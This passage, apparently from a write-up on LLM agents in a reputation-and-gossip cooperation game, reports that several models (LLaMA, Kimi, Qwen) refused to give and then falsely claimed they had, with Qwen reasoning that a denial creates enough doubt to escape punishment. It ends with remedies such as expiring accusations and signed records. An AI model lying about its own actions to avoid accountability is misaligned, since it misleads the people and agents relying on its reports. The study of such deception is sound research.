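Some false gossip did little harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once praised a donor that had given nothing, and Qwen once condemned one that had given, but both models still cooperated in most rounds. In another test, the researchers added two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience. This comparison doesn't show how much the lies reduced the regular agents' earnings.

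Letting donors report their own actions did much more damage to three of the models, LLaMA, Kimi and Qwen, which often refused to give and then claimed that they had given. The recipients could still report what had happened, so the log often held two contradictory accounts. In one case, Qwen reasoned that it could refuse and lie about it because others would be unsure which account to believe. A denial can protect a cheat even if nobody is convinced by it, as long as it creates enough doubt to prevent punishment.

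In theory, gossip can contain many errors and still deter cheating. Suppose donors act only on the latest report about a recipient, and each act of help takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the recipient 5. Giving is then worthwhile as long as the chance that a giver gets a bad report plus the chance that a refuser gets a good one is less than about 80%. But if honest agents get a bad report 20% of the times they give, they lose a fifth of the help they should receive. If a single bad report counted forever, nearly every honest agent would eventually lose its good reputation, as under Grim.

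The reservoir agents could therefore let old accusations expire and require any agent that disputes a new one to publish its own signed pump records. F could still tamper with its meter, but it could no longer create doubt just by denying an accusation.
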